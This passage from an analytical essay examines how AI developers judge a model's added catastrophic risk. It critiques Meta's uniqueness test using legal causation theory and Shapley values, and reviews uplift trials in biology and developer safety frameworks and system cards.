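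The first premise is easy to accept for the measures at stake here, because stopping development or withholding a model deprives researchers and businesses of it as well as attackers. Meta points to the value of advanced models for scientific research. Some safeguards are much less disruptive, however. For example, checking a customer's identity before allowing access to a sensitive function may inconvenience a few people.

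The second premise depends on what counts as preventing harm. A safeguard that delays an attack or makes it less likely to succeed has some value. If the premise requires a safeguard to make the harm impossible, it is too strict, because few precautions in any field do that.

The third premise is true only if the alternative is as good as the model. Suppose an attacker has a 0.30 chance of success with a rival's model and a 0.60 chance with Meta's. Withholding Meta's model would prevent 300 successes in every thousand attempts, even if the attacker switched to the rival's. The alternative also has to be equally cheap, easy to find and safe for the attacker to use.

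This example also shows that the conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. The uniqueness test would not count Meta's model as Critical, because the attacker could succeed without it. Yet withholding the model prevents harm, so by the second premise withholding it could be justified. The argument supports asking how much a model adds to the means an attacker already has. It supports the uniqueness test only where each alternative gives the attacker either no chance of success or the same chance as the model.

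The argument is more persuasive as a reason to reserve the harshest response for models that are necessary for the harm. Stopping development is costly, so a developer might reasonably demand strong evidence that it would make a large difference. But this doesn't justify treating a model as safe to release just because it isn't necessary. A developer could use the uniqueness test to decide when to stop development and a lower threshold to decide when to add safeguards. Meta's High level looks like an attempt to do this, but it excludes models that enable a scenario, which are some of the most dangerous ones.

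Meta also defends its approach as a way to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a capability alone. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes outcome-based thresholds as a way to handle capabilities that have both harmful and legitimate uses. The developer can focus on how someone would use a capability to cause a catastrophe, and these scenarios are likely to stay relevant as the technology changes.

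This is a good reason to examine the attacker's whole route to the harm, but it doesn't require uniqueness. A developer could trace the same route and ask whether the model makes success much more likely. An attacker's lack of a laboratory, for instance, would count against a high rating under either test. The availability of a rival's model doesn't affect whether Meta's model is capable enough to be dangerous.

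### What Meta published about Llama 4

Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on 5 April 2025, two months after it published the framework. According to Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion at a time.

The Llama 4 model card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025), describes how Meta tested for critical risks. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta used expert-designed tests to assess whether Llama 4 could "meaningfully increase" what malicious actors could do. For cyberattacks, it identified the capabilities an attacker would need and tested Llama 4 and other companies' models for them. The tasks included automating attacks and finding and exploiting security flaws.

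Meta found that the Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scores how much Meta discloses about its models, quotes this conclusion, but it is missing from NVIDIA's copy of the Llama 4 card. The card gives no matching conclusion for chemical and biological weapons.

It also does not include the scores from these tests, the names of the other models or a risk level for Llama 4. If Meta applied the framework, it presumably rated the models Moderate, because it does not release High models without first reducing the risk. Or Meta may have considered Llama 4 outside the framework, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

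The wording of the cyber conclusion does not show how Meta reached it, and outsiders cannot tell without the scores. The models may have been too weak to enable an attack, so Meta did not need to decide whether they were unique. Or they may have been capable of some dangerous tasks that other available models could do equally well. The phrase "plausibly enabling" fits the first explanation better, but "introduce" and the tests on other models are compatible with the second.

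Stanford CRFM gave Meta credit for publishing its risk thresholds, but not for disclosing its risk evaluation results. Meta had explained how it assesses the risk that remains after mitigation, but it did not publish the findings for Llama 4. It also did not disclose the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, or whether anyone outside the company had evaluated the models before release.

### A fuller assessment of a smaller model

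Meta later published much more detail about Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model that writes code and reasons about it. The technical paper, *CWM* (2025), reported that the model was within the Moderate level. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the tests behind that rating. The tests used the cyber and biological scenarios from the 2025 framework.

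Meta compared Code World Model with three open-weight models that it chose to represent what was already available: Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The table shows some of the results. In the hacking tests, a model succeeded at a task if it completed it at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
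|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 | not given |
| Practice machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not given |
| Virology troubleshooting, % correct | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 22.0 |
| Work with human pathogens, % correct | 31.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 | 31.0 |
| Molecular biology troubleshooting, % correct | 32.7 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 | 33.0 |

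Meta concluded that Code World Model was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risks from existing open-weight models. Its low cybersecurity scores support a low risk rating even without comparing it to those models. The model could not take over any of the ten practice machines, even though Meta told it what kinds of flaws they had and gave it the answer whenever it failed an intermediate step.

The comparison matters more in biology, where Code World Model scored about as well as human experts on all three tests in the table. The 2025 framework lists PhD-level proficiency among the capabilities that could enable several of its biological scenarios. Meta does not say whether the scores show that level of proficiency. It reasons instead that other available models scored as well or better, which is an argument about how much the model adds. The results don't show that Code World Model was dangerous,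 because an expert-level score on a written test is far from proof that someone could use the model to succeed in a laboratory.

Meta acknowledges that the models in its hacking tests had only basic software tools, and that none of the tests reproduced a full company network with active defenders. It also acknowledges that it did not retrain the model to remove its safety training or strengthen its harmful capabilities, because it assumed that the attacker was not an expert in developing language models. That assumption is important for an open-weight model because a more skilled person could retrain it and share the result.

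Meta released Llama 4 Maverick without publishing scores for its critical-risk tests. Later that year, Meta used it as one of the comparison models for judging whether another model added any risk.

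## When several routes lead to the same harm

Meta judged Code World Model against models that anyone could already download. In doing so, it relied on the uniqueness argument's premise that withholding what attackers can get elsewhere prevents no harm. This can be true of a single release, but it fails when two developers each treat the other's model as the available alternative, and when the alternative is harder to use than it looks.

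### Two models that do the same job

Suppose an actor succeeds in 2% of attempts without model A or model B, and in 20% with either model or both. Economists would call A and B perfect substitutes.

If model B is already on the market, attackers succeed 20% of the time whether or not model A is released, so A's marginal contribution is zero. By the same reasoning, B contributes nothing if A is already available. Yet in a thousand attempts, attackers succeed 200 times, compared with 20 without either model. Neither developer could have prevented any of the extra 180 successes by withholding only its own model.

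The result also depends on what each developer assumes about the other. Contributions in the table are in percentage points.

| Assumption | A's contribution | B's contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer expects the other to hold back | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| A comes out first, and each developer counts only models already released | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Each developer expects the other to release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

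Together the models add 18 points in every row, but their individual uplifts sum to 18 only in the middle row, where the whole rise is attributed to whoever released first.

The other two rows show a deeper problem, which is that the forecasts can be self-fulfilling. If two developers each expect the other to release, both will conclude that their models add nothing, and both will release. If each expects the other to hold back, both will find that their models add 18 points, and both may withhold. The uniqueness test is compatible with either outcome, although ten times as many attacks succeed when both release.

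This does not refute the premise for a developer acting alone. If B has already been released and the developer of A cannot change that, withholding A still leaves attackers at 20%. Neither developer could have prevented the harm alone, but it does not follow that the two could not have prevented it together.

### Two tools that are useless apart

Suppose an attacker needs a model to write instructions that only a specialised tool can carry out. The attacker still succeeds 2% of the time with just one of the two, but 20% of the time with both, so the model and the tool are complements.

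Removing either the model or the tool eliminates the entire 18-point rise, so each is necessary for it. Adding the two developers' assessments together would therefore give 36 points of extra risk, even though the attack succeeds only 20% of the time.

Each developer is still right about its own decision, since either could prevent the whole rise by withholding its product, but only one of them needs to. Once the tool is off the market, withholding the model too deprives legitimate users of its benefits without preventing any more attacks. Developers who each apply a necessity test may therefore restrict more than they need to when their products are complements, and may restrict nothing when they are substitutes.

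Whether one product adds anything to another can depend on who is using them. A novice may need a chatbot to understand a specialised tool, while an expert who already understands it gains nothing from the chatbot.

### How courts dealt with two fires

Courts had to decide cases where the harm could have happened another way long before AI developers faced the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's action. The test is appealing because it identifies whether the defendant made a difference. Meta's phrase "would not occur without this particular model" is the same test applied to a harm that has not happened yet.

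In the standard counterexample to the but-for test, Ann and Ben each carelessly start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have burned it down, so under the test neither Ann nor Ben caused the damage. Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination.

Judges have found that conclusion absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that where two culpable people each did enough to cause the harm alone, the law universally holds both liable. But Wright and Puppe (2016) find a few exceptions, including the US Supreme Court's decision in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), which insisted on the but-for test while hinting that the test might have exceptions.

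The case changes if Ann's fire burns the house down before Ben's arrives. Neither fire passes the but-for test even then, since Ben's would have destroyed the house a little later. But here courts hold Ann responsible and not Ben, because her fire pre-empted his. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, remarks that the exact meaning of both terms tends to remain elusive. The distinction still matters for AI, because an attacker with two equally good models may well use only one, and that model then resembles Ann's fire.

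One way lawyers have tried to save the but-for test is to describe the harm in more detail. Without Ann's fire, the house might have burned at a slightly different time or left different debris, so her fire was necessary for the destruction exactly as it happened. Wright and Puppe object that this method can turn anything into a cause. If the description of an injury mentions that the victim was wearing a hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury as described. The net-new test has the same weakness.

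Another adjustment treats the two fires as a single cause. The house would have survived if neither fire had occurred, so the pair was necessary. But adding an irrelevant item to the pair produces a group that also counts as necessary. For example, models A and B are jointly necessary for the extra attacks, and so are A, B and a pocket calculator, because removing all three would also prevent those attacks.

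When courts cannot establish what would have happened without the defendant's act, they sometimes ask whether the harm would have been as likely without it. This test suits AI models better, because a model usually makes an attack more likely without guaranteeing it. But it does not solve the problem of substitutes, because the chance of success is still 20% if only A or only B is removed.

### A necessary part of a sufficient set

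In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), the legal scholar Richard Wright built on earlier work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré to develop a different test. Under this test, known as NESS, an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. The conditions in the set must all have actually existed, and together they must have been enough to produce the result.

For Ann's fire, the test works as follows:

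1. Collect some of the conditions that existed, such as Ann's fire, the house, oxygen, dry grass between them and the absence of rain. Leave out Ben's fire.
2. Check that these conditions were enough to burn down the house. They were.
3. Remove Ann's fire from the set. What remains was not enough, so her fire was a cause.

The same steps applied to Ben's fire make it a cause too. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) explains that Wright requires only "weak" necessity, meaning that an event must be necessary within some sufficient set, however many other sufficient sets there were. The but-for test requires "strong" necessity, which an event lacks if something else would have produced the same outcome without it.

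Weak necessity also covers events that were not enough by themselves. Suppose five people each put a drop of poison in someone's coffee, and three drops are fatal. No single drop was sufficient, and none was necessary, because the other four would still have killed the victim. But each drop was a necessary part of a set of three that was enough to kill, so all five people helped to cause the death.

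In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court reached a comparable result about the COVID-19 pandemic. Some businesses had insurance against losses from cases of disease within a set distance, typically 25 miles. The government had imposed restrictions because of cases nationwide, and the insurers argued that a local case was not a cause of the restrictions if they would have been imposed without it. The court rejected this argument and held that all the cases up to the date of a restriction were equally effective causes of it, so one local case was enough for a claim. It also refused to weigh the few local cases against the many elsewhere, an approach it considered unworkable.

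Wright's test can contradict the uniqueness test when applied to AI. If an attacker used model A and not model B, the conditions that produced the attack included A but not B. On Wright's account, A was a cause of the attack even if B was equally good and the attacker would otherwise have used it. This alone does not make A's developer legally liable, because a court would also consider whether the attacker's deliberate crime broke the chain of responsibility.

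Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, object that Wright's test assumes a deterministic world. They imagine a bomb that explodes when a radioactive element decays. The element has a half-life of a thousand years but happens to decay after five minutes. If decay is truly random, no set of earlier conditions guaranteed the explosion. Planting the bomb was therefore not a necessary part of any sufficient set, so the bomber would not count as a cause under Wright's test. The but-for test gives the right answer in this case, but it too fails if a neighbour has planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later.

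This objection is a practical problem for using the test on AI models. A model that raises an attack's chance of success to 20% does not guarantee success. A defender of Wright could reply that some hidden detail, such as a guard's absence, settled the outcome of each attempt, so every successful attack had its own sufficient set of conditions. Investigators may be able to identify those details afterwards, but a developer deciding whether to release a model knows only the 20% probability.

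Fumerton and Kress also doubt that the test handles pre-emption. In one of Wright's examples, a collapsed bridge blocks a ship on its way to port, and another bridge further along the river has also collapsed. Wright holds that only the bridge that stopped the ship caused the delay. Fumerton and Kress reply that the other collapse also guaranteed that the ship would not arrive. To exclude it, Wright would have to separate conditions that cause a result from conditions that merely guarantee it, which comes close to using causation to define causation.

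Wright and Puppe answer that every step of a causal process must occur. Someone who swallows a fatal dose of poison and is beheaded an hour later has not died of poisoning, because that process never finished. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) finds a gap even in simpler cases, because the test does not define "sufficient". If a woman dies of poison, it is unclear whether the sufficient set must include that she was not immune.

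Wright's test would also be difficult for a developer to use because it counts too many things as causes. Fumerton and Kress describe a train crash that happened because a switchman failed to pull a switch. The crash also required that nobody else was watching him, so under the test Bill Gates's failure to watch him is also a cause. They do not think this ruins the test in court, where judges have other ways to narrow the list. But in an AI threat scenario, the list would include the attacker's electricity supply and school chemistry lessons as well as the model.

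Courts and developers also have different purposes. Courts generally assign responsibility for past harm, while a developer wants to know what its decision would change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar division among legal scholars. Those who see tort law as a means of correcting injustice want to know what really caused the harm. Those who see it as a way of encouraging efficient precautions often count anything that made the harm more likely. A developer's problem is closer to the one about precautions, so it needs to know how much its decision would change the likelihood of harm, as well as whether it would.

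### Dividing the 18 points

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced to game theory in 1953, is a way to divide a joint effect among its contributors. Each contributor's share is the amount it adds, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join.

| Order of arrival | Substitutes: A adds | Substitutes: B adds | Complements: model adds | Complements: tool adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
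| A, then B (or model, then tool) | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| B, then A (or tool, then model) | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Average | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The shares always add up to 18, so the rise can't disappear, as it can with substitutes, or be counted twice, as it is with complements. The method also treats the contributors equally, which seems fair when they play equal parts.

A developer still can't base its decision on the share, because the share can be the same in two situations that call for opposite decisions. A and the specialised tool each have a share of 9 points, but withholding A prevents nothing if B is available, while withholding the tool prevents all 18 points if the model is available.

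The figure of 9 is meaningful when the developer is unsure whether the other product is available. If p is the probability that it is, withholding a substitute prevents 18 × (1 − p) points on average, and withholding a complement prevents 18 × p. Both equal 9 when p is 0.5. If p is 0.9, withholding the substitute prevents only 1.8 points, while withholding the complement prevents 16.2. A developer that knows what is on the market can use a better estimate of p than 0.5.

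Shares also shrink as the number of contributors grows. With ten interchangeable models, each has a share of 1.8 points. If a regulator allowed any model with a share below 5 points, all ten would pass, and attackers would still succeed 20% of the time.

A division of this kind is more useful for sharing a bill, such as the cost of a monitoring system that several developers need. When the developers can act together, the full 18 is what matters for the decision. If their products are substitutes, both developers have to restrict them to prevent the harm. If the products are complements, restricting one is enough, and it makes sense to choose the one whose restriction would hurt fewer legitimate users. Some legal economists apply a similar principle when they place liability on the "cheapest cost-avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

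### What makes a route available

Perfect substitutes are unusual. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with neither model, 10% with the weaker model B, and 20% with A, whether or not B is also used. If B is already available, withholding A prevents 10 of the 18 percentage points that the two models add together. The Shapley value assigns 14 of those points to A and 4 to B, but A's developer needs the 10-point figure.

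To find that number, the developer has to estimate how well a particular actor would do with the alternative. At least six things affect this:

- **Access:** whether the actor can get hold of it at all. A company may offer a model only to customers it has checked.
- **Skill:** whether the actor can use it without training or help.
- **Money:** whether the actor can afford it, including any equipment it requires.
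- **Time:** how long it takes to produce a result, and whether the actor can wait.
- **Reliability:** how often it gives a correct answer, and whether the actor would notice a wrong one.
- **Risk of detection:** how likely it is to bring the actor to the attention of the police, and whether that fear would put the actor off.

Developers and their critics often cite the same few alternatives to a new model. Each has a different weak point.

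| Route | What it offers | What can put it out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A library | Established knowledge, cheaply and lawfully | The reader has to find and combine the right passages, and a book can't answer a question about what went wrong |
| A hired expert | Judgement, practical experience and answers to follow-up questions | The expert is expensive and may refuse, cheat or call the police |
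| A specialised design tool | Better results than a general model on one narrow task | The user may need training to set up the task and interpret the output, and the other steps remain |
| An older AI model | The same convenience as the new one | It makes more mistakes, and a novice may not notice them |
| An open-weight model | Use that no developer can monitor, and a copy that no developer can withdraw | The most capable versions may need costly hardware and some technical skill, unless another company runs them as a service |

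Small differences in reliability can grow over a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). An older model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The gap would be smaller for an expert user, who could catch some of the errors.

Delay can matter even if the slower route eventually works just as well. Suppose the police have a 3% chance each month of discovering a plot, and a plot that stays hidden succeeds 20% of the time. Preparations take six months with a new model, which gives the plot a 16.7% overall chance of success. They take two years with library books, which lowers the chance to 9.6% because the police have longer to discover the plot. Withholding the model would therefore prevent about seven successes in every hundred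 plots, even though the books contain everything the plotters need.

Counting a route just because it exists can be misleading, and the hired expert is the best example. Suppose a group would have a 40% chance of success with an expert's help and a 20% chance with a model's. The model could still add risk, even though an expert would help more, because few groups might be able to get one. If only 30% of groups could find and afford an expert, half of those would dare to ask, and one in five of the experts they asked would agree, then only 3% of groups would end up with an expert (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2).

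With no help, a group succeeds 2% of the time. Suppose 90% of groups could and would use the model, and any group with an expert still relied on the expert. The figures for a thousand groups would then be as follows.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that hire an expert | 30 | 30 |
| Groups that use the model | 0 | 873 |
| Groups with no help | 970 | 97 |
| Expected successes | 31 | 189 |

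The model adds about 158 successes per thousand groups, although a better route already existed. The calculation also overstates the expert route's success because it assumes that a group continues unaffected after a refusal, when the person who refused might have reported the group.

The numbers are invented, and the gap would shrink if most groups already included a trusted expert, because the model would then add very little. An argument from alternatives therefore needs evidence about what attackers would do, including how many would find the route, attempt it and succeed, not just a list of products that can perform the task.

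### Where the uniqueness argument still holds

The uniqueness argument is sound when the alternative is as good as the model for the attackers in question, as easy for them to get and use, and likely to remain so. The last condition is easy to overlook, but a rival that runs its model on its own servers can add safeguards next month or shut the model down. If there is a 30% chance that attackers will soon lose access to a perfect substitute, withholding the new model prevents 5.4 points on average (0.3 × 18) once that access might have ended. Releasing a new model also makes closing the old route less effective. While B is the only model available, shutting it down brings attackers from 20% back to 2%. After A's release, shutting down B achieves nothing unless A goes too, and if A is an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

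The clearest case that meets all three conditions is a website hosting an exact copy of an open-weight model that many other sites already host. If that copy were taken down, attackers could get the same file elsewhere just as easily. A model that provides established facts from widely available textbooks comes close, but it still saves a novice some work by finding and explaining them.

A new model is harder to defend in this way because developers usually release one to improve on what is available. If a company tells customers that its model is more capable, cheaper or easier to use than its rivals', it needs to explain why attackers would not benefit as well. It might have a good explanation, since a model that is better at drawing pictures, for example, may be no more help with a chemical weapon than existing models.

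## Uplift: measuring how much a model adds

The uniqueness test gives a yes-or-no answer. An uplift standard instead measures how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success, so a rise from 1% to 60% counts for far more than one from 59% to 60%.

Researchers estimate how much a model adds by running uplift trials, in which volunteers attempt a safe task that resembles part of an attack, some with AI models and some without. They can't measure this directly, because that would mean giving real attackers a model and counting the attacks.

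### How an uplift trial works

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial on whether AI models help novices with laboratory work that someone could misuse. Its design illustrates the usual steps:

1. Recruit people who resemble the actor in the threat scenario. The researchers wanted novices, so they chose 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques.
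2. Assign them to groups at random. If participants chose for themselves, the keenest might all pick the models, and their keenness would look like uplift. Here, 77 people got access to models and 76 formed the control group.
3. Control what each group can use. The control group had the ordinary internet with AI tools blocked. The other group had the same internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the assignment.
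4. Set the task. The participants had eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they worked with does not cause disease. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and nobody told them which materials to use.
5. Score the results blind. Assessors graded the samples without knowing which group had produced them, and anyone who dropped out counted as a failure.
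6. Work out what the results imply for a real attack.

The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of carrying one product from start to finish. The trial therefore measured success only at some steps of an attack. As in the invented four-step attack, a ratio measured at one step applies to the whole attack only if the model leaves the other steps unchanged.

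The baseline here was an internet without AI. A control group with older AI models could have produced a different figure.

### What happened in the laboratory

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only nine people completed all three, four with models and five without.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
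|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The first row includes too few successes, only nine, to show that models made no difference or got in the way. The 95% confidence interval for its ratio, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

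The cell-growing task shows the clearest sign of a benefit. Among all participants, a gap this large in the models' favour would arise about 6% of the time if models made no difference, which narrowly misses the conventional 5% limit for statistical significance. The result for regular attenders meets that limit. But the researchers tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and models had no effect on any task, at least one result would appear significant 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴).

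After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a single typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that models help at all at about 86%. The corresponding estimate for completing the three core tasks is 1.32. Because the analysis came after the main result, it is more useful for deciding what to test next than for establishing the amount of uplift.

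The group with models also got further through the tasks, even when it did not finish them. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and this group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 leads are not separate pieces of evidence, because the steps within each task follow one another, and a group that gets more people past the first step will tend to stay ahead at the next.

The participants' records suggest why the gains were small. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. The group with models submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Participants who used models heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used them lightly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can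 show manual technique.

Hong and colleagues conclude that average uplift was probably modest, but they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and people may since have become better at using them. The participants were also mostly students working four hours a day, and they may have lacked an attacker's motivation.

### Trials on paper and on screen

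Most uplift trials have not involved laboratory work. The public studies from 2024, including those by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, mainly tested whether people could plan a procedure or find information. In 2025, Anthropic ran longer trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these trials showed "notable uplift", which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3.

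Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift trials had tested one model at a time, some with only eight to ten participants. They recruited 57 novices to work on problems from eight computer-based biology tests and gave some of them access to several models at once. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, usually did one long task, either with or without models.

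Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of virology troubleshooting, they scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

These participants used models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so newer technology does not explain the larger gain. A likelier reason is that a model can answer a written question by itself, while laboratory work still requires a person to do physical tasks such as keeping cells alive. On many of the tests, the models alone outscored the novices using them. In those cases, the novices' scores partly measured how well they relayed the model's answers.

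In the one test that showed no gain, both groups received the main scientific paper behind a virology design problem. The control group scored 58.2%, and the group with models scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper replaced the search for information, where models would have helped most. That would help explain the gains in the other tests. But the result is weak evidence, because they acknowledge that they accidentally left out part of this task's instructions and that some models refused to help.

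Whether the planning trials justified Anthropic's 2025 decision to use stricter protections depends on whether a better plan on paper usually leads to a better chance in the laboratory. If practical skill is what stops most novices, the planning trials overstated the danger. The laboratory trial makes this more plausible, but its interval is too wide to show that Anthropic was wrong. Anthropic also had to decide before any of these results were available, and adding unnecessary protections would have been a less serious mistake than omitting necessary ones.

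### Differences, ratios and the number of attackers

Researchers can report the same result in ways that make it look larger or smaller. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so they rise faster than the chance of success. The table compares the measures, and its last row uses the trial's rounded figures.

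| Chance of success | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 3% | 2 points | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| From 40% to 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| From 5% to 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The novices' accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about 3.4, or by 12 percentage points. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but the two diverge as success becomes more common.

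The first two rows rank differently depending on the measure, as the invented difficult attack and common fraud did. A developer that sets its limit at twice the baseline would restrict the model in the first row and release the model in the second. With a limit of 10 points, it would do the opposite.

Neither measure includes how many people would use the model. Suppose one model raises the chance of a successful attack by 2 percentage points for each of 1,000 novices, and another raises it by 50 points for each of ten expert groups. If every novice and every group makes one attempt, the first model adds 20 successful attacks on average and the second adds five. A trial would make the second model look far more dangerous, because trials measure the gain per person or group.

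The order could change again, but only if each expert attack did more than four times as much harm as each novice attack, because novices gain 20 extra successes and experts gain five. The calculation also assumes that 1,000 novices would try, which no uplift trial can establish.

### What a small trial can miss

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. The table shows how many people each group needs for 80% power and a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none. The figures come from the standard formula for comparing two proportions with a two-sided test, not from any of the published trials.

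| Real rise in the success rate | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 20% | about 75 |
| From 5% to 10% | about 435 |
| From 5% to 7% | about 2,200 |

A trial the size of the laboratory one can therefore detect a fourfold rise from 5%, but would usually miss a doubling. Detecting a 2-point rise would take about 4,400 people, nearly 29 times as many as took part. An effect too small for any affordable trial to detect can still be large enough to matter. In the example with 1,000 novices, a 2-point rise added 20 successful attacks.

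Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, a one-sided test would have had 90% power to detect that gap. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, but these rates were also too high. At the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to roughly 12%.

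If a developer reported "no significant uplift" from such a trial, that result would reflect the trial's size as much as the model. The confidence interval is more informative because it shows which effects remain possible.

Making the task easier would produce more successes and more statistical power. More than half the control group managed to grow cells, for example, so a benefit was easier to detect on that task. But a task that most novices can do without help is unlikely to be what holds attackers back. Realistic tasks are hard and yield few successes to compare. Recording intermediate steps and completion times helps, provided that people who get further would eventually succeed more often.

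### How uplift becomes a threshold

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, as follows.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who would use the model | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
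| What the model must do | "Significantly help" them obtain or make a weapon and use it | Substitute for scarce expertise, so that the team can do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | An event comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

CB-1 is an uplift threshold defined by the word "significantly" rather than a number. CB-2 is harder to classify because it requires more than a large uplift but does not require uniqueness. A model can meet it even if the team could get the same help by recruiting a specialist. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of success alone, 20% with a model and 40% with a specialist. The model quadruples the team's chances but helps less than the specialist would, so on a strict reading it does not meet CB-2.

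Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to open a foreseeable path to severe harm. In April, the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. The company tests models against an "alert threshold" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model sets off the alert, the company assesses how close it is to that level and plans a response, which usually includes more safeguards.

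Google DeepMind looked for weapons scenarios in which its Gemini 3 Pro model could plausibly give attackers "meaningful uplift leading to additional expected harm at a severe scale". Like marginal risk, expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, and a threshold based only on the gain per person would leave that number out. Google DeepMind (2025) used almost the same phrase when it introduced a critical level for harmful manipulation.

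The drawback is that the company has to estimate quantities for which there is little evidence. It drew on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and its own judgement, and called the estimates "highly uncertain". It uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise.

### Significant uplift below the threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same model with extra safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 abilities but judged that it had not crossed CB-2, although the company believed that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

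Part of the evidence came from three exercises with people.

| Exercise | Who took part | What Anthropic compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a biological catastrophe | Five teams of three: a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced model user | All teams had the model, and the card describes no control group | Teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps |
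| Planning with a novel chemical agent | Ten chemists with PhDs, working alone | Seven with the model, three with only the internet | Significant uplift over the control group, mostly rated as moderate |
| Protecting a crop from an engineered disease | Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using models | Three teams with plant-disease specialists, three with generalists, all with the model | Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team |

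The chemistry exercise is closest to an uplift trial, but it included only seven chemists with the model and three without it. Suppose five of the seven had produced a workable plan and none of the three had. If the model made no difference, all five successes would still fall in the larger group 8% of the time by chance. Anthropic graded the plans on a scale, which provides more information than a yes-or-no result, but the system card does not include the grades.

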